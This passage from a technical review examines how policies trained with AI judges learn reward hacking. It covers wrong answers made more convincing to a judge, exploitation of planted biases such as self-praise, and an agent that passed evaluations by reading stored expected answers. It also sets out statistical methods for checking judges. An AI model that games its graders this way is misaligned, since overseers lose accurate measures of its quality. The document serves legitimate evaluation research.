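The table shows how little the fixed test revealed. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

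| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.99 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.34 | Kept rising |

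The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the one with the lowest seemed to succeed. The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results. Success seemed to depend on whether the judge had learned from the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores.

But the last two judges had not solved the problem. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently earned its high scores by misleading the judge instead of helping the user. It also fooled gpt-oss-120b, although only the Qwen judge's scores had been used as rewards. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against such answers did not help.

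The same policy also received inflated scores from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6% and Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, at 85.2%. The two Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark. Still, a high score does not rule out reward hacking, even when the judge is from another family and had no part in training.

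### One model as both policy and judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used questions with definite answers so that the evaluation did not depend on another model's judgment. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judged whether its own answers were correct. In each of two rounds, it gave four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

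Zhou used the answer key only to check final answers to 1,319 separate test questions, and neither the policy nor the judge saw it. On average over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have wrongly concluded that the policy had improved greatly.

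The difference between these two shares depends on the policy's accuracy *a* and on the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, *t* and *f*:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{a t + (1-a) f}_{\text{share accepted}} - a = (1-a) f - a(1-t)$$

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *t* was about 0.964 and *f* was 0.651, so the gap was 0.507. In one run, *f* then rose to 0.906, which by itself would widen the gap to about 0.71. The average gap after training was 0.735.

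The gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, because the judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but it is simply arithmetic. It is useful because it shows how much room there is for hacking. The experiments came close to the limit when accuracy was low:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, little reasoning | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 |
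| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, little reasoning | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, full reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the first two rows by turning off the model's extended reasoning and asking for a brief answer in a fixed format. Qwen3-4B normally solves most of these problems, so the large gap does not show how it would behave in ordinary training on grade-school mathematics. The gap is more relevant to a small policy working on problems that are hard for it even with full reasoning.

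Two checks support the conclusion that the judge's rewards caused the gap. When Zhou had the original, untrained judge score the new answers, it also accepted far more of the wrong ones, so the answers had become more convincing. When the preference pairs were chosen with the answer key instead of the judge, training barely changed the gap and raised accuracy by about three points.

The result also appeared outside the Qwen family. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs had no such rise, so a developer who tested a judge in only one training run could miss the problem.

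### Larger siblings, other families and a panel

A stronger judge might be expected to catch errors that fool a small one. Zhou had several other models score the Qwen3-4B policy's answers from before and after the first round of training. This table shows one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | *t* − *f* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.059 |
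| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.051 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.086 |

The larger models from the same family did better than the policy's own judge but were still not reliable. Qwen3-14B had the largest difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates, and it was only 0.165. Judges from other families had no clear advantage. Gemma accepted more wrong answers than any Qwen model. Llama accepted fewer, but it also rejected far more correct answers than the other judges, and the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 75% to 65%.

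An answer passed the panel only if all three judges accepted it, yet the panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. The judges' shared errors explain only a small part of this. Each judge accepted so many wrong answers that, even if their errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% of wrong answers in this run (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Panels can reduce favouritism in evaluation, but the models being evaluated aren't being trained to satisfy the panel.

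Zhou also used the panel's verdicts as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in this training, accepted 56% of wrong answers before it and 85% after. The policy had apparently learned to write wrong answers that most judges accept. Training the Qwen policy on verdicts from Llama alone also left a gap of 0.40.

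A larger judge from the same family can accept wrong answers even when no training takes place. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge chose the one it rated best. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, the share of chosen programs it accepted was 38 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap was 59 points. Developers who use a judge to select DPO pairs from many attempts face the same risk.

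### Having the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve each problem itself before giving a verdict, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing the two and could accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The policy's answer was visible in both cases. The test used only 128 questions, so 1.2% probably represents a single wrong answer. In the full test of 1,319 questions, a judge that never saw the policy's answer accepted wrong answers at about the same rate and accepted 97% of correct answers.

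This works because a judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot be higher than its own error rate:

$$f \le 1 - \text{accuracy of the judge's own answers}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone, so the limit was about 7%. The 71.9% rate under the first set of instructions is about ten times that, which suggests that the judge was not really working independently. It could see the policy's answer and tended to reason towards it.

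The remedy changed the order of work, but it also replaced the judge's general impression of quality with an exact match between two answers. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that worked alone could also reason at length, writing up to 2,048 tokens compared with 256 for the ordinary judge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stricter comparison and the extra reasoning.

Using verdicts from a judge that worked alone as the training reward prevented the hacking. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the experiment doesn't show that this reward improves the policy. The training was short, and even rewards from the answer key had raised accuracy by only three points.

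The remedy also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In the coding experiment, writing a solution first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 points to 23, but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong. This favors using a larger model from the same family as the judge instead of the policy. But related models may make the same mistakes, and this method doesn't catch mistakes the judge shares with the policy. If a judge gets 30% of problems wrong and always makes the same errors as the policy, the formula gives little protection on those problems.

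The method is also hard to apply to open-ended answers such as essays, which, unlike solutions to mathematics problems, have no final answer to match. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, and leaves this for future work.

### Biases planted in the judge

It is usually hard to tell which of a judge's preferences a policy is exploiting, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to the reward. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the judge was Qwen3.5-27B, a later and larger model with the same family name. One copy of the judge scored each answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. A second copy checked whether the answer had a certain irrelevant feature, and if so the policy received an extra 0.5 points.

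The researchers tested four features, one at a time: particular words, a friendly closing tone, a fixed layout, and self-praise, meaning that the answer commends itself. Self-praise is different from self-preference, since any model's answer can contain it. The table shows the training step at which the policy began to exploit each bonus:

| Planted bias | Following instructions | Health questions |
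|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Friendly tone | No hacking | 68 |
| Fixed layout | 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The policy did not exploit every bias, even though the bonus was worth half the normal scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the two runs without hacking, the policy hardly ever produced the feature by chance, so it had little opportunity to learn from the bonus. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that a flaw matters only if the policy happens to produce answers that trigger it.

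To explain the differences in timing, the researchers compared how common each feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were only a little over half the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so early in training the reward for quality worked against the bonus for self-praise. The features that the policy exploited first were about equally common in both kinds of answer. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only six cases of hacking.

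Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On a test of following instructions, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Someone using only a general chat benchmark could easily have missed this damage. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the instruction-following policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, slightly higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without it.

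The experiment shows what a policy can do with a strong, simple bias, but it doesn't measure the size of a same-family judge's natural biases. The reward without the bonus came from the same Qwen judge, so any family preference would have affected every run. In a check of 24 training steps, that reward differed from people's scores by an average of 0.095, so it was a reasonable but imperfect measure of quality.

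### A judge that was not hacked

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge built on Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model of the same family, and found no sign of reward hacking. For each solution to a math problem, the judge gave a probability that the final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key or writing out any reasoning.

The researchers averaged the probabilities over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted them with a formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers by other models:

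$$r = \sigma\big(1.036 \,\log\tfrac{p}{1-p} - 0.556\big)$$

Here *p* is the judge's averaged probability and *r* is the reward. For example, a probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The aim is calibration, so about 71% of the answers with that reward should be correct.

After 100 steps of GRPO, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had changed as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy |
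|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key, and the result with random rewards shows that training alone does not explain the improvement. Throughout training, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been hacking the judge, the average reward would have risen above that accuracy.

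Calibration may not be what prevented the hacking. The ordinary Qwen3.8-27B judge showed no sign of it either, and its average reward stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two judges. Both judges were about 15 times the size of the policy, which could reason in full and already solved most of the test problems. These conditions left less room for a gap than in Zhou's main experiment.

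A second experiment used only problems that the policy mostly failed. The calibrated judge was overconfident on these, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Even so, the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed between 9% and 10% during 50 steps of training. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training began. A policy that gets most problems wrong therefore has more opportunity to hack the judge, but it is less likely to discover how if the judge rejects most wrong answers.

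Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and they ran each experiment only once and only on mathematics. They also trained for only 100 steps, which may be too few to reveal a flaw that is hard to find. The policies trained by Wang and colleagues started exploiting the bonus for self-praise only after more than 450 steps, although steps differ in size between projects.

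## Checking the judge against actual quality

Most checking of a judge against gold labels should happen before training, when a bad judge is still easy to replace. Some checking has to continue during training, because the judge's errors can change as the policy's answers change.

### Labelling the policy's own answers

The team samples prompts at random from the training set, has the policy answer them and asks people to label the answers. Public benchmark results are a poor substitute, because a judge's accuracy varies greatly with the material. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026), a study of turning preference data into prompts, tested a judge on 300 labelled pairs from each of several datasets. The judge picked the better of two technical answers 74% of the time, but it picked a secure program over a vulnerable one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

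People should label answers without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which checkpoint wrote each answer. Their labels should take the same form as the judge's. If the judge compares two answers, people compare the same two in random order. If it scores sentences, people score each sentence given the same preceding text, with access to sources for factual claims.

It also helps to label a second sample, drawn only from the pairs that pass the selection rules. DPO trains on those pairs alone, and answers that the judge overrated tend to be more common among them.

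Some answers have more than one defensible label. One rater may accept "About eight minutes" as an answer to the question about sunlight, and another may find it too vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared ways of handling this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. When raters had to choose a single label, the judge selected sometimes performed up to 31% worse than the one selected when raters could mark every label they considered reasonable.

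### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. It can be high for a useless judge. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach if they each kept their own acceptance rate but labelled at random. If both accept half of the answers, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.60. For the judge that accepts everything, $p_e$ is 0.90 and kappa is zero.

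The difference between raw agreement and kappa matters because many judges are lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. If 90% of the items are valid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% agrees with people 89% of the time, but its kappa is only about 0.25. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) analysed some 541,000 verdicts by 21 judges and also found that raw agreement systematically overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

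Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, had OpenAI models judge the citations in an AI agent's research reports. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the verdicts, and each comparison used 45 of them:

| Question for the judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source support the claim? | 80.0% | 0.60 |
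| Is the source relevant? | 77.8% | 0.23 |

Raw agreement is almost the same for both questions, but kappa is much lower for relevance. The published figures imply that the researcher considered 43 of the 45 sources relevant and the judge 33, so the two would have agreed on most sources even by chance.

Kappa alone also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In all ten disagreements about relevance, the judge rejected a source that the researcher accepted, so the low kappa reflects strictness. The judges in the Singapore project were too lenient. A team needs the true-positive and false-positive rates to tell these cases apart.

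Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends chance-corrected agreement, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It also recommends using several judges and scoring the same answer more than once to see whether the result changes. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores for the same text varied considerably between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst case. Stable scores are only a minimum requirement, because a judge that always picks the first answer is also perfectly stable.

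### How many labels a team needs

For a proportion *p* estimated from *n* independent labels, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a judge agrees with 75% of 200 labels, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 labelled examples. With 40 examples and the same agreement rate, the margin is about 13 points, so 40 are enough to identify a very bad judge but not to choose between two fairly good ones.

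To choose the judge for their main experiments, Krishnan and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, a model from a different family than the policy, on 20 pairs about mathematics, 20 about common misconceptions and 40 pairs of technical answers. It was right on 70%, 60% and 65% of them, respectively. They describe all three results as clearly above chance, but a judge that guessed would score at least 60% on 20 pairs about a quarter of the time. They rejected another model for scoring 50% on mathematics, although it scored 80% on misconceptions and 65% on technical answers. If the rejected model saw the same pairs, each model was right on 52 of the 80.

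The false-positive rate is even harder to estimate, because only the wrong answers count towards it. If 50 of the 200 labelled answers are wrong and the judge accepts 40% of those, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. A team can reduce this margin by labelling more answers until it has enough wrong ones.

Sentences from the same answer also provide less information than sentences from different answers, because the judge's errors on them are often correlated. If each answer has *m* sentences and the judge's errors within an answer have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the measured agreement rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten sentences per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Two hundred sentences then provide about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin at 75% agreement rises from 6 points to 10.

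Human annotators make mistakes, so a judge can't realistically be expected to agree with them perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, using a modest number of labelled examples. That test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes several people's labels for each, and replaces one person's label with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panel.

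The newer test often needed only about 100 items. Models passed it in roughly half of the settings, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. A pass is good evidence that the judge can take the place of one more person on answers like those in the sample, but it doesn't show that the judge can do so on the answers a policy writes after hundreds of training steps.

### Separate labels for tuning and testing

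A judge tuned on one set of labels needs to be tested on different labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge rated software quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Its exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning to 51.9% on the full set of 54.

Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the judge matched the same 12 both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers had scored only 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39, so some of the mismatches could be errors in the reference scores.

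Choosing the best of several prompts inflates the winning prompt's score on the tuning set, even if none of the prompts contains anything specific to that set. Suppose six versions of a prompt would each agree with people 60% of the time in the long run. If their results were independent, the best of the six would score about 76% on average on a set of 15 items.

Lumer and colleagues saw a similar drop when an automatic search rewrote their research agent's prompts. The prompts that did best on 24 tasks raised the score by 0.202 on those tasks but by 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to choosing the best prompts with a noisy judge on a small sample of tasks.

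The remedy is to divide the labels before any tuning and keep one part for a single final test. Rewrithe prompt further may not help anyway. In the software project, four rounds of prompt changes failed to improve the judge's agreement on the full set. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, when the judge used the same criteria but wrote its reasons before the score.

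### Planted errors, swapped answers and answer keys

A random sample may contain few examples of a rare but serious mistake. To test whether the judge catches such a mistake, a team can plant one in a good answer, for example by changing "eight minutes" to "eighteen minutes" in the answer about sunlight. The team then knows the correct verdict without further labelling.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this kind of test at MagicSchool, which provides AI tools for schools. False alarms from its 21 automated evaluators were taking up too much of its analysts' time. The company softened the criteria and required repeated runs of a judge to agree before flagging a message. This cut confirmed false alarms by 99%, but it could also have made the evaluators miss real problems. When tested on artificial examples of the worst failures, all 21 still caught every one.

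A judge that catches all of 60 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as about 5%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the policy's own. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, the judge that did so badly on vulnerable programs was right on 98% of pairs in which the worse program contained transplanted bugs. The two datasets may differ in other ways, but a team that tested only planted bugs would have missed the weakness.

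A team can also plant a test case that no honest answer could pass. In the project described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one contract-review case required the agent to report a harmless full stop as a serious violation. The case was a mistake, but it proved useful when an agent passed all 47 cases, including this one. The agent had found the expected answers in stored files, and without access to them it passed 68.1%. Such a case detects leaks in the evaluation, regardless of the judge's quality.

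Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias but misses any preference that does not depend on position. The five judges that Soumik tested had a position bias of at most 0.04, so all of them would look nearly unbiased in a swap test despite their much stronger preference for Markdown.

Other changes that leave the content alone can also expose these preferences. When Soumik compared short answers with expanded versions, Llama and the two Gemini judges favoured the longer ones by 0.24 to 0.44, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter ones by 0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When Soumik cut some answers off early, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was necessary.

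Answer keys make it possible to measure the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates without human labelling. But a key usually covers only the final result, so an answer with faulty reasoning may still be counted as correct, and a key cannot be used to measure tone or usefulness. Results from one subject may also not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge the smaller Gemma 3 12B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate was 0.64 in mathematics but only 0.18 in biology.

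### Correcting a pass rate

A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the share of answers it accepts. Let *θ* be the true share of correct answers and *p* the share that the judge accepts. With *t* and *f* again standing for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates,

$$p = \theta t + (1-\theta) f = f + \theta\,(t-f)$$

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *t* − *f* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

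If the judge accepts 80% of answers, with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.40, the corrected share of good answers is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 0.73.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. The uncorrected share is not always too high. It equals the true share when

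$$\theta = \frac{f}{f + (1-t)}$$

With the rates above, this is about 0.89. The judge overrates policies that are right less than about 89% of the time and underrates those that are right more often.

The correction has its own margin of error. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers, and the team estimates its error rates from 200 labelled answers, of which 145 are correct. The formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues then puts the margin around the corrected estimate of 73% at about 9 points either way. But if those 200 answers are a random sample from the same policy, the labels alone give an estimate of 72.5% with a margin of 6 points, so adding the judge's 1,800 other verdicts makes the estimate less precise.

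A better judge changes this. With a false-positive rate of 0.05, the margin of the corrected estimate falls to about 4 points. Fiedler also tested a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here *h* is the share of labelled answers that people consider correct, and the two *p* terms are the shares that the judge accepts among all answers and among the labelled ones. The method sets *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If *h* is 72.5%, the judge accepts 80% of all answers and 82% of the labelled ones, and *λ* is 0.5, the result is 71.5%. If the judge provides little information, *λ* is near zero and the result stays close to *h*.

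Corrections can work well when a judge's errors are stable. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a regression that estimated each judge's error rates from five human-labelled datasets. Its largest error in estimating quality was 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the best way of combining the 14 judges' votes.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether the two items in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from reviews of scientific papers, were similar. It then used the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the share of similar pairs for the judge's errors. In a labelled sample, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 others as similar. At those error rates, if the judge marked 10% of all pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. The study notes that the correction assumes the same error rates for every pair.

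### When the judge's error rates change

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of correct answers changes, provided that *t* and *f* do not. Training can break this condition, because it rewards the policy for wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the false-positive rate rises from *f* to *f′* and the team keeps using the old value, the corrected estimate becomes

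$$\hat{\theta} = \theta + (1-\theta)\,\frac{f'-f}{t-f}$$

Suppose that half of the policy's answers are correct both before and after training. The judge's true-positive rate stays at 0.95, but its false-positive rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70, so its acceptance rate rises from 67.5% to 82.5%. After training, the correction with the old error rates gives an accuracy of (0.825 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 77%. With the new false-positive rate, it gives (0.825 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70), or the true 50%.

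The error can be much larger. In Zhou's experiment with a hidden answer key, the judge accepted 93.8% of answers after training. Correcting that figure with the error rates from before training would give an estimated accuracy of about 92%, but the true accuracy was 20%.

A judge's error rates also differ between policies. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma 4 judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B but 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Family preference is probably not the main reason, because Mistral Large, an unrelated judge, showed a similar difference (0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Using one set of error rates for both policies led to a confident conclusion that the worse policy was better.

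Fiedler's simulations show why weak judges are especially risky. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by *t* − *f*, so the same mismatch causes three times as much error when *t* − *f* is 0.2 as when it is 0.6. When *t* − *f* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting the verdicts with shared error rates gave a result further from the truth than leaving them uncorrected.

The team therefore needs fresh labels from the current policy at several points in training. With 200 labels at each of two checkpoints and agreement near 75%, the margin of error on the change in agreement is about 8.5 points, so the team could easily miss a smaller change. Between rounds of labelling, the team can run a cheaper check using prompts with an answer key hidden from both the policy and the judge.

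Netflix does something similar with a judge that screens AI-written explanations of why a viewer might like a title. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), the system handled several hundred thousand explanations a week during a trial, and people rescore about 300 a week. If the judge's verdicts drift from theirs, Netflix retunes it, and a person has to approve any change to the criteria. Another model checks whether the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason as the human raters, which can reveal when the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Netflix has not published figures showing how well the procedure works.

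### Rescoring by a judge from another family

Human labelling is slow, so some teams also have a judge from another family score the same answers. Song and colleagues did this for the dementia-care policy, Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the judge. The trained policy held ten conversations with a simulated patient in each of 200 scenarios, and both the Qwen judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored all 2,000 conversations.

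The two judges' total rewards had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the correlations for the three parts of the reward ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. In 47 cases the judges disagreed about whether a conversation was unsafe, with a reported kappa of 0.87. Song and colleagues conclude that the policy is unlikely to be exploiting quirks of the Qwen family.

The 0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. GRPO compares only conversations from the same scenario, but a correlation across all 2,000 conversations also reflects differences between easy and hard scenarios, which any competent judge would notice. If those differences caused 80% of the variation in scores and the judges agreed on them completely, a correlation of 0.55 within scenarios would produce 0.91 overall.

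The safety figures are also hard to reconcile. A kappa of 0.87 with 47 disagreements in 2,000 conversations implies that each judge flagged about 10% as unsafe. In the main evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 found violations in only 2.1% of the trained policy's conversations. At that rate, 47 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.43. The Qwen and DeepSeek judges may have been much stricter than Claude, but Song and colleagues do not report how many conversations each one flagged.

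The study's human evaluation is better evidence of quality. Ten caregivers and experts compared responses and consistently preferred the trained policy to the alternatives. Claude's scores matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.64, and most of the mismatches were pairs that people considered tied. This agreement supports using Claude for the final evaluation, but it does not test the Qwen judge that supplied the rewards.

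Lumer and colleagues used a judge from another model family to check an improvement in their agent. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and smaller GPT models judged its citations while a search process rewrote its prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 then rescored the original and improved versions on 12 tasks. Its scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the GPT judges on the same tasks. If the new prompts had mainly exploited a preference of the GPT family, Claude's scores should have shown a smaller gain than the GPT judges' scores.

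But an average gain over only 12 tasks would have a margin of error of about 0.18, judging by the variation in the 500-task test, and both gains were smaller than that. The search also changed only the agent's prompts, not its weights, and used 240 runs. Reinforcement learning often uses thousands of runs, which gives a policy more chances to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

Agreement between judges from two families does not prove that the answers they accept are good. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are correct, and both judges accept the same 48 correct answers and the same 35 wrong ones. Their verdicts match perfectly (a kappa of 1), but 42% of the answers they accept are wrong. Judges from different families often share errors, and one may have been trained on the other's outputs. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to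 judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Disagreement between the judges is more informative, especially if the outside judge scores the policy both before and after training. If the training judge's average score rises from 6.0 to 8.0 while the outside judge's rises from 6.0 to 6.3, the policy has probably learned something that mainly raises the training judge's scores. If both averages rise to 8.0, the team still needs human graders or an answer key to find out whether the answers have improved.
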